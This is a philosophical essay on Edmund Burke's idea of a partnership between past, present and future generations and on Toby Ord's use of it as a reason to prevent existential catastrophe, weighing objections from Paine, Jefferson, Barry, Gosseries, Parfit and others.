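# Burke's Partnership of Generations as a Reason to Safeguard Humanity

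## What Burke meant by a partnership of the dead, the living and the unborn

In 1790 the Irish-born politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and people not yet born. Writers on human extinction now cite the idea because it suggests that a generation that let humanity perish would fail its ancestors as well as its descendants. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses it this way in *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or permanent bad rule. A common reason for worrying about these risks is longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In the book's second chapter, *Existential risk*, Ord (2020) gives the betrayal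 of our past as another reason.

Philosophers do not all define existential catastrophe the same way. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it in terms of lost potential or lost expected value. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not intend "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

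### The passage and its purpose

Burke wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, published on 1 November 1790, in answer to a sermon by Richard Price, a Dissenting minister in London. Price preached on 4 November 1789, two days after the French National Assembly confiscated the estates of the Catholic Church, to a society that met each year to celebrate England's revolution of 1688. He said that the English people had the right to choose their own governors, to dismiss them for misconduct and to frame a government for themselves. *Burke and the French Revolution I* (Canavan, 1999) describes the theory that Burke saw behind these claims. In that theory, each man starts as a sovereign individual with natural rights, and society is an artificial arrangement that such individuals make by contract to protect those rights and can therefore undo.

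In *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*, Burke concedes that "Society is indeed a contract," but he separates this contract from the ordinary kind. The state is more than "a partnership agreement in a trade of pepper and coffee", which merchants enter for a small, temporary gain and may dissolve whenever they like. Canavan suggests that Burke either accepted the social contract as a commonplace of his age or saw that denying it would lose him the argument at the outset. Either way, he kept the word and changed what followed from it. Merchants can end a trading contract by agreement because their agreement is what binds them, whereas Burke's contract binds people because of its purpose.

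Burke thinks the state serves more than our "gross animal existence", the bodily needs of creatures who soon die. Its partners also work together at all of science and art, at every virtue and at perfection itself. Because the ends of such a partnership "cannot be obtained in many generations", the partners must include "those who are dead, and those who are to be born" along with the living. Every generation takes over work that others began and hands it on unfinished, so the work belongs to all the generations together.

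Continuing someone's work does not by itself create a partnership with them. A builder who takes over a half-finished house need not be the partner of the dead man who laid the foundations, and may owe him nothing. Burke bases the partnership on a contract larger than any state. The contract of each particular state, he writes, "is but a clause in the great primaeval contract of eternal society", which links lower natures with higher ones and the visible world with the invisible. Canavan identifies this primeval contract with the moral order that God established. A few lines later, Burke explains that God gave human beings a nature for virtue to perfect, and therefore willed the state as the means of perfecting it. On this view, the living have duties across generations because they are subject to a law that neither they nor the dead imposed and that no vote can repeal.

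The same law limits revolution but does not quite forbid it. Particular states may not dissolve themselves "at their pleasure", in the hope of improvement, and Canavan regards that phrase as the key to Burke's sentence. Burke allows an exception only for a necessity so pressing that it "is not chosen but chooses".

Burke's passage on the partnership comes in the middle of a defence of the Church of England. He argues that an established church consecrates the state, and that one of the main reasons for consecrating it is to stop "the temporary possessors and life-renters" of the commonwealth from acting as if they owned it. He warns the living against cutting off the entail or committing waste on the inheritance, because this would leave their successors "a ruin instead of an habitation". Both terms come from English land law. An entail fixed the descent of an estate so that the present holder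 could not sell it away from the heirs, and waste was lasting damage by someone who held the land only for life.

The ruin he has in mind is social. Lawyers would stop studying the law their predecessors had built up. Parents would not know what to educate their children for, because the standard of honour would keep changing. Skill in arts and manufactures would decay. Within a few generations the commonwealth would crumble "into the dust and powder of individuality", and men, though still alive, would become "little better than the flies of a summer". Burke permits reform if the reformer approaches the faults of the state as he would "the wounds of a father", but he soon turns to his practical point, church property. He sees no harm in a bishop having ten thousand pounds a year, and he assures his French reader that every public man in Britain condemns the confiscation in France.

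The survival of the species is not part of Burke's partnership. Elsewhere in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, he calls English liberties an "entailed inheritance" and likens the constitution to "the great mysterious incorporation of the human race", a body whose members die while the whole is never old or young. Burke wants the constitution to last as humanity does. Later readers have to reverse this comparison, because he took for granted humanity's permanence, which Ord thinks is now in danger.

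Burke also writes that "People will not look forward to posterity, who never look backward to their ancestors." This is a psychological claim, and he offers no evidence for it. If it is true, even someone who thinks we owe the dead nothing has a reason to cultivate respect for them, because the habit makes people better guardians of the future.

Burke's account of the state can stand without his theology. Law & Liberty's *Burke Among and Beyond the Whigs* presents it as a rival to the theories of Thomas Hobbes and John Locke. In this account, the state grew out of the choices of many generations rather than a single agreement, and its members are born into it. This is a plausible explanation of where institutions come from, but it does not establish what anyone owes to the people who built them, and Burke's contemporaries attacked him on this point.

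### Paine, Jefferson and the rights of the living

The most popular reply came from Thomas Paine, the radical who had argued for American independence. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Paine calls the dead and the unborn "two nonentities, the one out of existence and the other not in", who can never meet, and asks what obligation could exist between them. Canavan thinks the partnership sentence provoked this question. In Paine's text, though, the question is part of an attack on Burke's reliance on a declaration in which the Parliament of 1688 submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine answers that no parliament can have such a power. He argues that since even a parent in England loses control over a child at twenty-one, men a century dead cannot control a nation. Old laws, he says, stay in force only because the living decline to repeal them, and "the non-repealing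 passes for consent".

Most of this concerns authority, and a reader can accept it while still believing that we owe the dead something. A stranger lying injured in the road has no authority over a passer-by but may still have a claim on his help. Paine's remark that when a man dies "his power and his wants cease with him" is harder to answer. If the wants do cease, nothing we do can serve or thwart them, and a duty to the dead has no content.

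Paine cannot dismiss the unborn as easily as the dead. He accuses the Parliament of 1688 of acting as a usurper "over the unborn", which assumes that the unborn have rights. So his argument implies that future generations have a claim on us but past ones do not.

Thomas Jefferson had reached a similar position fourteen months before Burke's book came out. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, he takes it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no powers or rights over it. In property law, usufruct is the right to use something that belongs to another and to enjoy what it yields, so long as one does not damage it. For example, someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but not fell the trees.

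Jefferson applies the principle first to debt. If a man could bind his land to pay his debts, he might "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come", and the land would in effect still belong to him after his death. The same holds for a nation, and Jefferson calculates how long its promises can last. Using a French mortality table, he imagines a society with 23,994 births a year. It would contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over twenty-one, and half of those adults would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. After about nineteen years, most of the people who agreed to a debt are dead, and the debt should lapse. He adds that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

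He also concludes that the living may take back lands that earlier generations gave to the church in perpetuity and may abolish hereditary offices. Burke would use the partnership to protect these arrangements.

But a usufruct carries a duty. We too will die, so if the dead had no right to use up the earth before we arrived, we have no right to use it up before later generations arrive. Monticello's *Generational Debt* limits people to what they can fairly use during their own lives. Jefferson's letter does not develop the point very far. He writes that the living may manage the earth and its produce "as they please" during their tenure, and he worries far more about debts and laws than about physical ruin. Still, someone who destroyed the orchard would plainly have broken the terms of the usufruct. This argument for protecting the future does not appeal to ancestors, so anyone who also appeals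 to them has to say what they add.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a reply dated 4 February 1790, Madison objects that nature gave the living the earth "in its natural State only". The dead improved it, and their improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". A generation may also borrow for the sake of its successors, for instance to repel a conquest whose evils they would have inherited, and it is then fair that they help to repay the debt. But the debts charged to the living must not exceed what the dead advanced to them, and he thinks few national burdens would pass this test. Madison did not draw on Burke, whose book appeared nine months later, and his argument rests on benefits received, with no need for a divine order. He does assume that the living can owe a debt to the dead, which Paine would deny.

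### Dees: interests in place of consent

In *A Partnership for the Ages* (2023), the philosopher Richard Dees makes the fullest recent attempt to rebuild Burke's partnership, dropping both Burke's theology and his deference to inherited institutions. Dees starts by admitting that the language of contract misleads, since the dead, the living and the unborn could never have made an agreement. Nobody can enforce the terms either, because those who break them are always gone before those they harm can complain, and any umpire would belong to the living generation and so have a stake in the result.

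Dees grounds the duties in interests rather than consent. They have authority only because they generally advance the interests of each party and of all the parties together. Burke's partnership is more like a marriage than a medical practice, which the doctors who share it will end once it stops paying. Each spouse has their own aims, but both also want the marriage itself to last, because they can then plan around it. Dees treats the partnership as a useful way of arranging duties that one might be able to derive without it, and does not claim that it is morally fundamental.

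The scheme therefore needs the dead, the living and the unborn all to have interests. Dees assumes that the living do. Future people raise what Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will be conceived, so if we burn oil recklessly, the people who later suffer for it would never have existed had we been careful. It is therefore hard to say that we made them worse off. Dees leaves this problem to others, noting that virtually nobody concludes from it that we owe the future nothing. Parfit proposed that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person.

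For the dead, Dees appeals first to ordinary judgements. A grandmother asks to be buried beside her husband of fifty-five years, but her family puts her in her birth family's crypt. Most people would say the family has set back her interests. David Hume made Adam Smith his literary executor, but Smith failed to publish Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*. Hume had foreseen this and arranged for his nephew to publish the book if Smith did not, which suggests how much he cared about an event he would never see.

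Dees's account of the partnership needs only the philosopher Janna Thompson's modest claim that people have "life-transcending interests", meaning interests in things beyond their own lifespan. This answers part of Paine's objection, because the grandmother held her interest while she was alive, so it had an owner even though the event that thwarted it came later. Ernest Partridge, Joan Callahan and James Stacey Taylor side with Paine, arguing that the dead do not exist and so cannot have interests.

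The examples do not settle the matter. A sceptic can agree that the family behaved badly but attribute the wrong to the broken trust or the distress of relatives who knew what she wanted. That explanation is harder to give when nobody living knows or minds, and many people still feel that something has gone wrong in such cases. Dees concedes that his claim is controversial, and that even if the dead have interests, it does not follow that we have duties to them or that such duties weigh much.

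### Reciprocity, respect and the nation

The argument moves from interests to duties through reciprocity. But later people cannot improve the lives of those who came before them, so it is unclear how generations could reciprocate. Some philosophers reply that generations overlap, and the young can look after the old. For Dees, reciprocity requires only consistency, meaning that no generation may impose on another an obligation it would not fulfil itself. If we think our predecessors should have left us a decent world, we must leave one to our successors.

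He derives from this a duty to leave the world at least as good as we found it, if we can, and somewhat better to make up for the resources we have used. How much people must sacrifice to meet this duty depends on their circumstances. The generation that fought the Second World War had to give up far more than its children did, though the children should have been ready to do the same against a similar threat. Dees thinks that people who knew about climate change and pandemics and did not prepare have forfeited some of their descendants' gratitude.

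The rule is conditional, so a generation that sincerely expected nothing from its predecessors could do nothing for its successors without being inconsistent. To close this loophole, one has to point out that the generation has already taken the benefits, whatever it says it expected. That reply is closer to Madison's argument than to a rule of consistency.

Earlier generations, in turn, have an interest in seeing their projects and traditions carried on, an idea for which Dees draws on Samuel Scheffler and G. A. Cohen. Dees asks later people to respect these traditions but not to obey them, since a duty to obey would let the dead govern the living, as Paine feared. Later people should take a sound tradition into account when they decide, and follow it if other things are equal. They may discard it, but only after a deliberate process that weighs what they would lose.

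Dees uses the Confederacy as his test case. One of his ancestors, Thomas Jones, was a wheelwright in the 35th Texas Cavalry, on the side that fought to preserve slavery. Dees feels some respect for him and shame at the association, but sees no reason to carry on any tradition he might have passed down. The Confederate soldiers believed in their cause and many died for it, but that gives later people no reason to continue it, because the cause was evil. Dees adds that our own cherished projects may turn out to be just as mistaken, in which case our descendants should drop them.

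This is surely the right verdict on the Confederacy, but it weakens the argument. If the wishes of the dead count only when what they wanted was worth wanting, then most of the reason to continue it comes from its worth, and their wishes add only a little. Dees accepts roughly this, and speaks of giving their vision "some added weight". He treats preventing nuclear war and catastrophic climate change as a duty to later generations, who have an interest in inheriting a world where life is worth living, and not as a duty to the dead. His duty of respect might still apply to such disasters, though he does not make this argument himself. He insists that we should not let an inheritance disappear without thought, and a civilisation that blundered into its own destruction would have done that.

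Dees also limits the partnership to national societies at most, and says he is not thinking of the world as a partnership, "at least not yet". Americans do not belong to the same society as the native peoples of 1450, nor do the modern French belong to one with ancient Gaul, though he allows that this is a matter of degree. A shared sense of a common past, often partly invented, holds a nation together over time. That sense can last even when the culture changes greatly, as it has in Quebec. The culture there once centred on devout farming families and has since become urban and cosmopolitan, but its people kept their memory of defeat in 1759 and of the discrimination that followed.

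Burke leaves a little more room for a partnership of all humanity. He describes attachment to our "little platoon" as the first link in a chain that leads to "a love to our country and to mankind". But loving mankind is less than being in partnership with it. Anyone who wants to count all of humanity as partners has to say what work they share and include the people of 1450 whom Dees leaves out.

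## Ord's argument from the past, premise by premise

For Ord, the work that all of humanity shares is accumulating knowledge. In an April 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, he uses Burke's idea of a partnership of generations to explain how humans got so far. If each generation had to start from nothing, he says, we would still have Palaeolithic technology and could not make even a crude iron shovel. Making one requires recognising iron ore, making charcoal, building a hot enough furnace and hammering the metal into shape. Nobody could work all that out alone in one lifetime. People managed it because each generation learned what the last one knew and added a little.

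Knowledge of this kind has also come to us through people whom Dees leaves out of his partnership. Many of the native peoples of 1450, for example, grew maize, which earlier Americans had bred from a wild grass and which people now eat all over the world. If the partners are those who added to what we know and use, those farmers are partners too.

Ord calls the living "the trustees of this vast inheritance". He says that if we became the first of 10,000 generations to fail to pass it on, we would be the worst of them all. The figure of 10,000 comes from dividing the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed by about 20 years for a generation. Using 25 years would give 8,000 generations without changing the argument.

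The comparison gives earlier generations slightly too much credit. Ord thinks humanity became a danger to its own survival only last century, with nuclear weapons, so nearly all of the 10,000 generations could have failed to preserve humanity only through bad luck. But the fact that they couldn't destroy humanity would not make us any less at fault if we did so through recklessness.

### One of five reasons

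The argument from the past is one of five that Ord gives for protecting humanity. The most obvious is about the present, since almost any realistic catastrophe would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. Another is about the future and everything our descendants could do and enjoy over millions of years or more. Ord also argues from what he calls civilizational virtues. He treats humanity as a single agent, much as people talk about America's interests, and compares it to an adolescent who risks a whole life for the next few hours. Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or at least with intelligence or consciousness, which would give events here cosmic significance.

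Ord says the argument from the future "moves me the most". He offers the others because he thinks a reader needs to accept only one of the five. Earlier discussions often relied on the claim that even a tiny chance of extinction matters enormously, because the future could hold 10<sup>30</sup> people. Ord always found this "a bit like a trick". He compares it to a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the mistake but still don't believe the conclusion. He adds that people from the humanities find it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions this way.

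His wish to appeal to people with different moral views predates the book. Wiblin (2017), in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, introduced an interview with Ord by claiming that future generations should be our first moral concern whether one's ethics rests on common sense, consequences or rules. That claim was about the welfare of future people, while the argument from the past might also appeal to someone who doubts that their welfare gives us much reason to bring them into existence.

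Any one of Ord's five arguments, if sound, gives us some reason to prevent an existential catastrophe, but the arguments could differ greatly in weight. If 10<sup>30</sup> future lives count, losing them could outweigh almost anything else, whereas a debt to our ancestors stays the same size however many people come after us. Someone who accepts only the argument from the past should want to protect humanity, but need not agree with Ord about how much to give up for it.

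### The steps, and what we inherited

Ord goes through the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Earlier generations built nearly everything we have and handed it down to us.
2. Because we received it, we owe something in return.
3. We cannot repay the dead, so we meet the debt by paying forward, which means benefiting the next generation.
4. An existential catastrophe would end the handing on.
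5. So we have a reason to prevent one, and this reason does not depend on counting future lives.

In *The Precipice* Ord also writes that we would fail to achieve our ancestors' dreams and would betray the trust they placed in us. Those charges depend on what our ancestors wanted, and Paine thought that a person's wants end at death. The five steps are easier to defend against that view because they depend only on what our ancestors gave.

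Step 1 is hard to deny, although we also inherited some things we would rather not have, such as the nuclear weapons that came with physics. Earlier generations made much of what we inherited for their own benefit rather than as a gift to us. The builders of the first railways, for example, wanted to move coal and make money, and the lines outlasted them. This matters for step 2, because people do not usually think they owe something for a benefit that others produced for themselves and left behind.

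### Does receiving a gift create a debt?

The political philosopher Brian Barry objects in *Justice as Reciprocity* (1979) that even a real gift may create no debt. Suppose a stranger offers you a toffee apple out of the blue, and you accept it and enjoy it. Barry cannot see that this gives you even the slightest obligation to hand out toffee apples to other people. Our inheritance from past generations looks like an even weaker source of debt, because you could have refused the toffee apple, but nobody can refuse the language they grow up speaking.

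*Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries 2008) sets out the view that Barry attacks and calls it descending reciprocity. On this view, the present generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one, and it owes at least as much capital as it inherited. Capital here includes technology, institutions, culture and the environment as well as buildings and machines. Gosseries grants that a donation cannot by itself oblige anyone to give something back. He suggests that a defender of reciprocity can answer that people who keep everything are free riders. They travel on an "intergenerational railway" without buying a ticket, and so take advantage of the sacrifices of everyone who came before.

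Page (2007), in *Fairness on the Day after Tomorrow*, similarly considers reciprocity between generations as fair play, alongside the more familiar idea of reciprocity as mutual advantage. Fair play means roughly that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share of the work. The railway is a poor illustration of this principle, though, because a fare dodger chooses to board the train, while we are born into the scheme we share with other generations.

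Gosseries has a better image, an uninhabited mountain hut that hikers use one after another, with a posted request to leave it as clean as they found it. Suppose a hiker arrives in a storm and finds a stack of dry firewood. He burns all of it and leaves the next morning without cutting any more, though he had an axe and plenty of time. Most people would say he behaved badly, even though he never asked for the wood or promised to replace it.

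The wood serves a different purpose from the toffee apple. The stranger gave you the apple to eat, so once you have eaten it, the gift has served its purpose. The hikers cut the wood to keep the hut usable for whoever came next, and it stays usable only if visitors replace what they burn. The man who burns the stack and leaves without replacing it has used up other people's efforts to keep the hut going.

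This seems to be the best reply to Barry, but it covers only part of what we inherited. Languages, sciences, crafts and seed stocks are like the firewood, because people took trouble to teach or preserve them so that others could carry them on. The railway lines are more like the toffee apple, or something you find on the pavement. It helps Ord that the part resembling firewood is very large, and that without what our predecessors taught us, we could do little with the objects they left behind. So Barry is right that receiving a benefit is not enough to create a duty, but a narrower version of step 2 withstands his objection.

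Other difficulties with reciprocity are less serious for Ord's argument. Gosseries gives the example of a person with multiple congenital disabilities who will give society less than she receives. Few of us think we must care for her because she, or anyone else, has given us something, so reciprocity cannot be the whole of justice. Ord can agree, since he offers reciprocity as one reason among several.

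Gosseries also points out that a first generation, having inherited nothing, would owe nothing and could squander whatever it had. Every generation is in the same position with its own inventions. On this view the earliest humans had almost no duty to keep humanity going, and the duty grew along with the inheritance. That is odd, because extinction 200,000 years ago would have prevented everything since, but an argument based on inheritance will be weak for people who inherited very little.

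Some evidence suggests that the feeling behind the argument is common. In *Pay It Forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2025) ran games in which players could give to strangers, sometimes after receiving a gift from someone else. Both altruism and indirect reciprocity led players to pass kindness on, while a dislike of unequal outcomes discouraged some of them. This suggests that Ord's appeal could move people. Barry could accept the result without changing his mind, because people often feel grateful impulses they have no duty to act on.

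### Why pay the next generation?

Step 3 redirects the debt from past generations to future ones because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes, people who never live at the same time cannot exchange anything. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* defends indirect reciprocity, in which "A gives to B but B gives 'back' to C". The present generation takes responsibility for later ones because it is indebted to earlier ones.

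We still need a reason why C should get the payment. Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, treats the direction of repayment as a separate problem for any theory of this type. When an ordinary creditor dies, the debtor pays the creditor's heirs. Our ancestors' heirs are, in the first place, us, so under the usual rule we would owe the debt to ourselves and could consider it settled.

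The hut example gives a better explanation. The hikers who cut the wood never expected to get it back. They left it for whoever came next, so the natural way to do one's part is to replace it for the next visitor. If our ancestors kept up languages and sciences so that people could go on using them, then passing them on is likewise the right response, and we do not need a rule for transferring debts to explain why.

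It is less clear to whom we would then owe the duty. Ord mentions two possibilities: a reciprocal duty to people in the past, or a duty to future people that is "rooted in obligations to people in the past". Gosseries thinks obligations to the dead make sense only if the dead exist in some morally relevant way, which many people deny. He adds that a liberal state should stay neutral on such questions, so it would be awkward for a government to justify its policies by what it owes the dead. A duty to future people would avoid this problem if it didn't depend on a debt to the dead, but it leads to a worse one at the next step.

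### Providing for heirs and having them

Step 4 fits some kinds of existential catastrophe better than others. It fits collapse most easily, because our successors would exist but receive far less than we did, so we would plainly have failed to pass on the inheritance. Under permanent bad rule, they might still have full libraries and working power stations, but we would have handed them much worse institutions, which Gosseries counts as part of the capital.

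Extinction is a harder case, because it leaves no successors to be deprived. Suppose a man leaves money in trust for his daughter's future children. The trustee must look after the money and must not spend it on himself. The daughter decides not to have children and eventually dies. The trustee has done nothing wrong by not persuading her to have them, and English law would normally return the money to the man's estate. His duty to provide for any beneficiaries did not include making sure that there were some.

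Ord's trustees of humanity seem to be in the same position. A duty to hand on what we received governs how we treat the next generation, but does not obviously require us to have one. Gosseries separates these questions at the start of his 2008 article. He thinks we can work out how to treat later generations fairly, given that humanity will probably endure, while staying agnostic about whether it should. He also considers the possibility of everyone freely deciding to stop having children, and is not persuaded by the philosopher Hans Jonas's case that this would be immoral.

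The size of the next generation raises the same difficulty. Gosseries tests theories of reciprocity by asking how what we owe under them changes when the population rises or falls. Suppose we owe each of our successors as much as each of us received. If there are half as many of them, we owe half as much in total. If there are none, we owe nothing, so we would meet the duty by dying out.

Ord could reply that real extinctions would rarely look like this. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ended humanity would kill children who are already alive. These children are already heirs, so the trustee would clearly breach the trust by killing its beneficiaries. This is true of most of the dangers that worry Ord. However, killing the children is wrong mainly because they lose their lives. That is the argument from the present, and the appeal to our ancestors adds little to it. To see whether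 the past matters separately, we need a case like one Ord himself mentions, in which everyone disappears painlessly at the end of a natural life.

We can test this by changing the trust example. Suppose the trustee secretly gives the daughter a drug that makes her infertile. He has obviously wronged her, but he also seems to have wronged her father, because he accepted the father's money for a purpose and then made that purpose impossible. No grandchild has a complaint, because none ever existed. If this is right, preventing heirs from existing can betray the person who set up the trust, even though merely failing to produce heirs does not.

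But we can say this only if the father still has a claim on the trustee after his death. If we owe the duty to our successors, extinction removes everyone to whom we owed it. If we owe it to our ancestors, the duty survives extinction, but we have to accept that the dead can have claims on us. So Ord's argument works against a painless extinction only if we accept such claims, which Paine would reject. The trust also differs from our inheritance because the father wrote down what the money was for. Our ancestors left no such instructions, so we have to guess their purposes from what they did.

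### From Burke's nation to Ord's potential

The conclusion in step 5 is meant to give a reason that does not depend on how many people would live in the future or how well. It mostly does so, but this limits what the reason can support. If we must hand on only as much as we received, we may not have to do very much. *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations* (2015) rejects indirect reciprocity as too undemanding to explain why doing very little about climate change would be wrong. The standard can also fall over time, because a generation that inherited a half-ruined world would owe its children only a half-ruined world.

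Ord wants to protect humanity's potential, which he defines by the value of the best futures we could realistically bring about. This is much larger than the present stock of capital. Suppose something permanently prevented civilisation from improving, and it stayed exactly as it is for the next million years. Every generation would hand on what it received and pay its debt in full. On Ord's definition this could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential.

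He could answer that we inherited an open future along with the shovels and the libraries, so closing it would leave our successors with less than we got. This is partly right, because our ancestors did widen the range of futures open to us, for instance by inventing writing and medicine. But nobody made the billions of years for which the sun will shine, or the planets around other stars. If step 2 rests on the effort people made for us, it can cover the possibilities they created but not those that existed anyway.

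The point also shows how much Ord changes Burke's idea. Burke's partners were the members of a particular state, who were to preserve its constitution and church, whereas Ord's are the whole species, who must preserve the ability to reach a very good future. A future society could abolish every institution that Burke loved and still fulfil humanity's potential. Ord might also consider it a disaster if England kept those institutions permanently but humanity never fulfilled its potential.

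This makes Ord's version easier to defend against Paine and Jefferson, who objected above all to letting the dead govern the living. Ord gives the dead no authority over laws or property, and he is enthusiastic about how much has changed. He points out that lifespans have more than doubled in the last 200 years, and that almost everyone used to live below what we now call the extreme poverty line. The living may change nearly anything as long as they do not destroy humanity's chance to continue. But Ord's version loses the shared laws and government of a state, which made it easy to say whom Burke's partnership included and what it was for. The 10,000 generations are linked instead by a chain of teaching and learning, and most of those who took part had no idea that it would lead to us.

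### Who may inherit

Ord thinks humanity's heirs need not be human. In the interview he says he sometimes writes "humanity or our rightful heirs" because evolution or genetic engineering may turn our descendants into something else, and because we might create digital beings to replace us, "artificial intelligences of some sort". He would count such beings as heirs if they could achieve one of the best futures open to us, but not if their existence had very little value.

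The idea of paying forward doesn't rule this out. The hiker owes firewood to the next person who needs the hut, whoever their parents were. Families have long adopted heirs to carry on a name or a business, and a digital being that learned mathematics and music from us and took them further would be continuing our ancestors' work in a fairly literal way. Once the partnership extends beyond a nation to everyone who ever added to human knowledge, biological descent is already only a small part of what connects its members.

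Ord's test, however, is about how good the successors' future would be, while the argument from the past is about what they receive. Suppose our digital successors lived splendid lives but had no interest in anything humans had made, and deleted all of it. They might fulfil our potential in Ord's sense. But the handing on that began with the first stone tools would have stopped, so on the argument from the past we would have failed our ancestors.

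Ord says that other beings will replace us only if we choose it, and he wants people to make that choice deliberately and carefully. But the people choosing would be whoever is alive at the time. In a partnership, one partner cannot normally hand the business to strangers without asking the others, and Burke would have recognised this as a case of the living cutting off the entail. Ord could reasonably reply that the dead no longer get a vote, but that is in tension with the claim that we hold everything in trust from them.

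If humanity died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, Ord would not count its achievements as part of our potential, however impressive they were. A defender of the partnership can use the argument from the past to explain this, since we would have handed that species nothing. But if it dug up our libraries and learned to read them, it would inherit more from us than digital successors who had deleted everything we left them.

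## Would extinction wrong the people who made sacrifices for us?

A painless extinction that everyone chooses is a good test of whether we owe the past anything, because nobody alive has a complaint. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, published after his death in 2017, Derek Parfit imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when these people die. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether we would have acted wrongly.

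Parfit expects some pessimists to say no, because they think it is wrong to inflict the suffering in most lives on new people. He finds this view less plausible than it once was, since our successors could prevent most suffering. But some optimists would also say no. They think life is usually worth living, but that nobody loses from the choice, because the living get what they want and the people who would have come after them never exist.

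### The No Complainants Claim

The optimists' answer fits what Parfit calls the No Complainants Claim, that an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it wrongs. The claim is appealing partly because it explains why most people think it wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but pain, but see nothing wrong in a couple deciding not to have a child who would have been happy. Only the suffering child would ever exist and so be able to complain.

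Parfit had rejected a similar principle thirty years earlier. In *A Reply to Sterba* (1987), he gives up the premise that an act cannot be wrong if it is bad for nobody who ever lives, because the premise makes the non-identity problem impossible to solve. Burning oil recklessly, for example, seems wrong even if it changes who is born. In the later article, he grants that the No Complainants Claim has some force but thinks it covers only part of morality, because it leaves out reasons to benefit people. He promised to return to the claim but never did, as Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) point out in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*.

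Beard and Kaczmarek argue there that existence can be good for a person even if it is not better for them than never existing, so failing to create someone who would have had a good life can wrong that person. Many people who accept the No Complainants Claim will find it hard to believe that someone who never exists can have a complaint. In another article, Beard and Kaczmarek look for complainants who did exist.

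### Liver Transplant

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argue that a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less morally worthwhile.

Their main example is Liver Transplant, a case Kaczmarek and Beard restate in a later article, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* Jeff is very ill through no fault of his own and needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation.

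Most people would say that Jeff has treated Michael badly. But Jeff's drinking doesn't make Michael worse off, because Michael loses the ten years either way. It only changes how much good his sacrifice does. If a laboratory had grown the liver without anyone sacrificing anything, Jeff's death would be just as sad, but no donor would have a grievance. So Michael's grievance seems to come from what he gave up.

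If so, we can wrong people without making them worse off. The argument needs this, because nothing we do now can shorten the lives of people who are already dead. Michael is presumably alive when Jeff starts drinking, but that does not seem to matter much. If a bus had killed Michael a week after the operation, it would be odd to conclude that Jeff was free to waste the liver, though someone who thinks the dead have no interests could still conclude that.

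Kaczmarek and Beard turn the case into a general principle, the sacrifice account. They call it the Unfinished Business Account, but Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, uses that name for a different view that does not depend on debts to the dead. Under the sacrifice account, a beneficiary wrongs the person who made a sacrifice by failing to promote the good it made possible, if certain conditions hold. The sacrifice must be great, and the act must be supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond duty. Someone who merely repays a loan, for example, gets no say in how the lender uses the money. The giver must also reasonably judge that the act will enable the beneficiary to achieve a greater good. This condition probably rules out Dees's Confederate ancestor, since it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably judge that fighting to preserve slavery would do more good than harm.

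In the case of extinction, the living are in Jeff's position. Some past people made great sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. If we ended humanity, we would throw away what those people made sacrifices for. Everyone alive in this scenario has agreed to extinction and so has given up any complaint, but the dead have not. Because the dead once existed, someone who accepts the No Complainants Claim can accept that extinction wrongs them.

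This argument avoids the problem of the trustee whose beneficiaries are never born, because we would owe the duty to the people who made the sacrifices. It also doesn't depend on Burke's partnership, or on any other relationship between generations beyond one person giving something up and another benefiting.

### Does a gift need an agreement?

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns disputes Kaczmarek and Beard's description of the wrong as a betrayal of trust. She argues that trust needs a prior agreement, which we cannot have with people who died before we were born. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed your trust.

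Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray your trust, but with adequate justification. By trust they mean only that you expected your neighbours to act rightly, and that acting rightly meant getting as much good as possible out of what you gave up. The neighbours therefore have a reason to set up the fund. But they may badly want the kitchen, and giving it up might be too much to ask of them.

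Finneron-Burns seems to be right about the kitchen. You might be disappointed, but you attached no conditions, and English courts generally treat money given only in the hope that it will be used a certain way as an outright gift. However, her example leaves out how large a sacrifice you made, and a billionaire would hardly notice a million dollars. Suppose a retired cleaner gives the neighbours her life savings of $50,000 so that their children can go to college. If they buy a kitchen with it, they have behaved shabbily, even though she asked for no promise either. This suggests that a large enough sacrifice can give the recipient reasons to do what the giver hoped, even without an agreement. Kaczmarek and Beard need only this claim, and they accept that "trust" may not be the right word.

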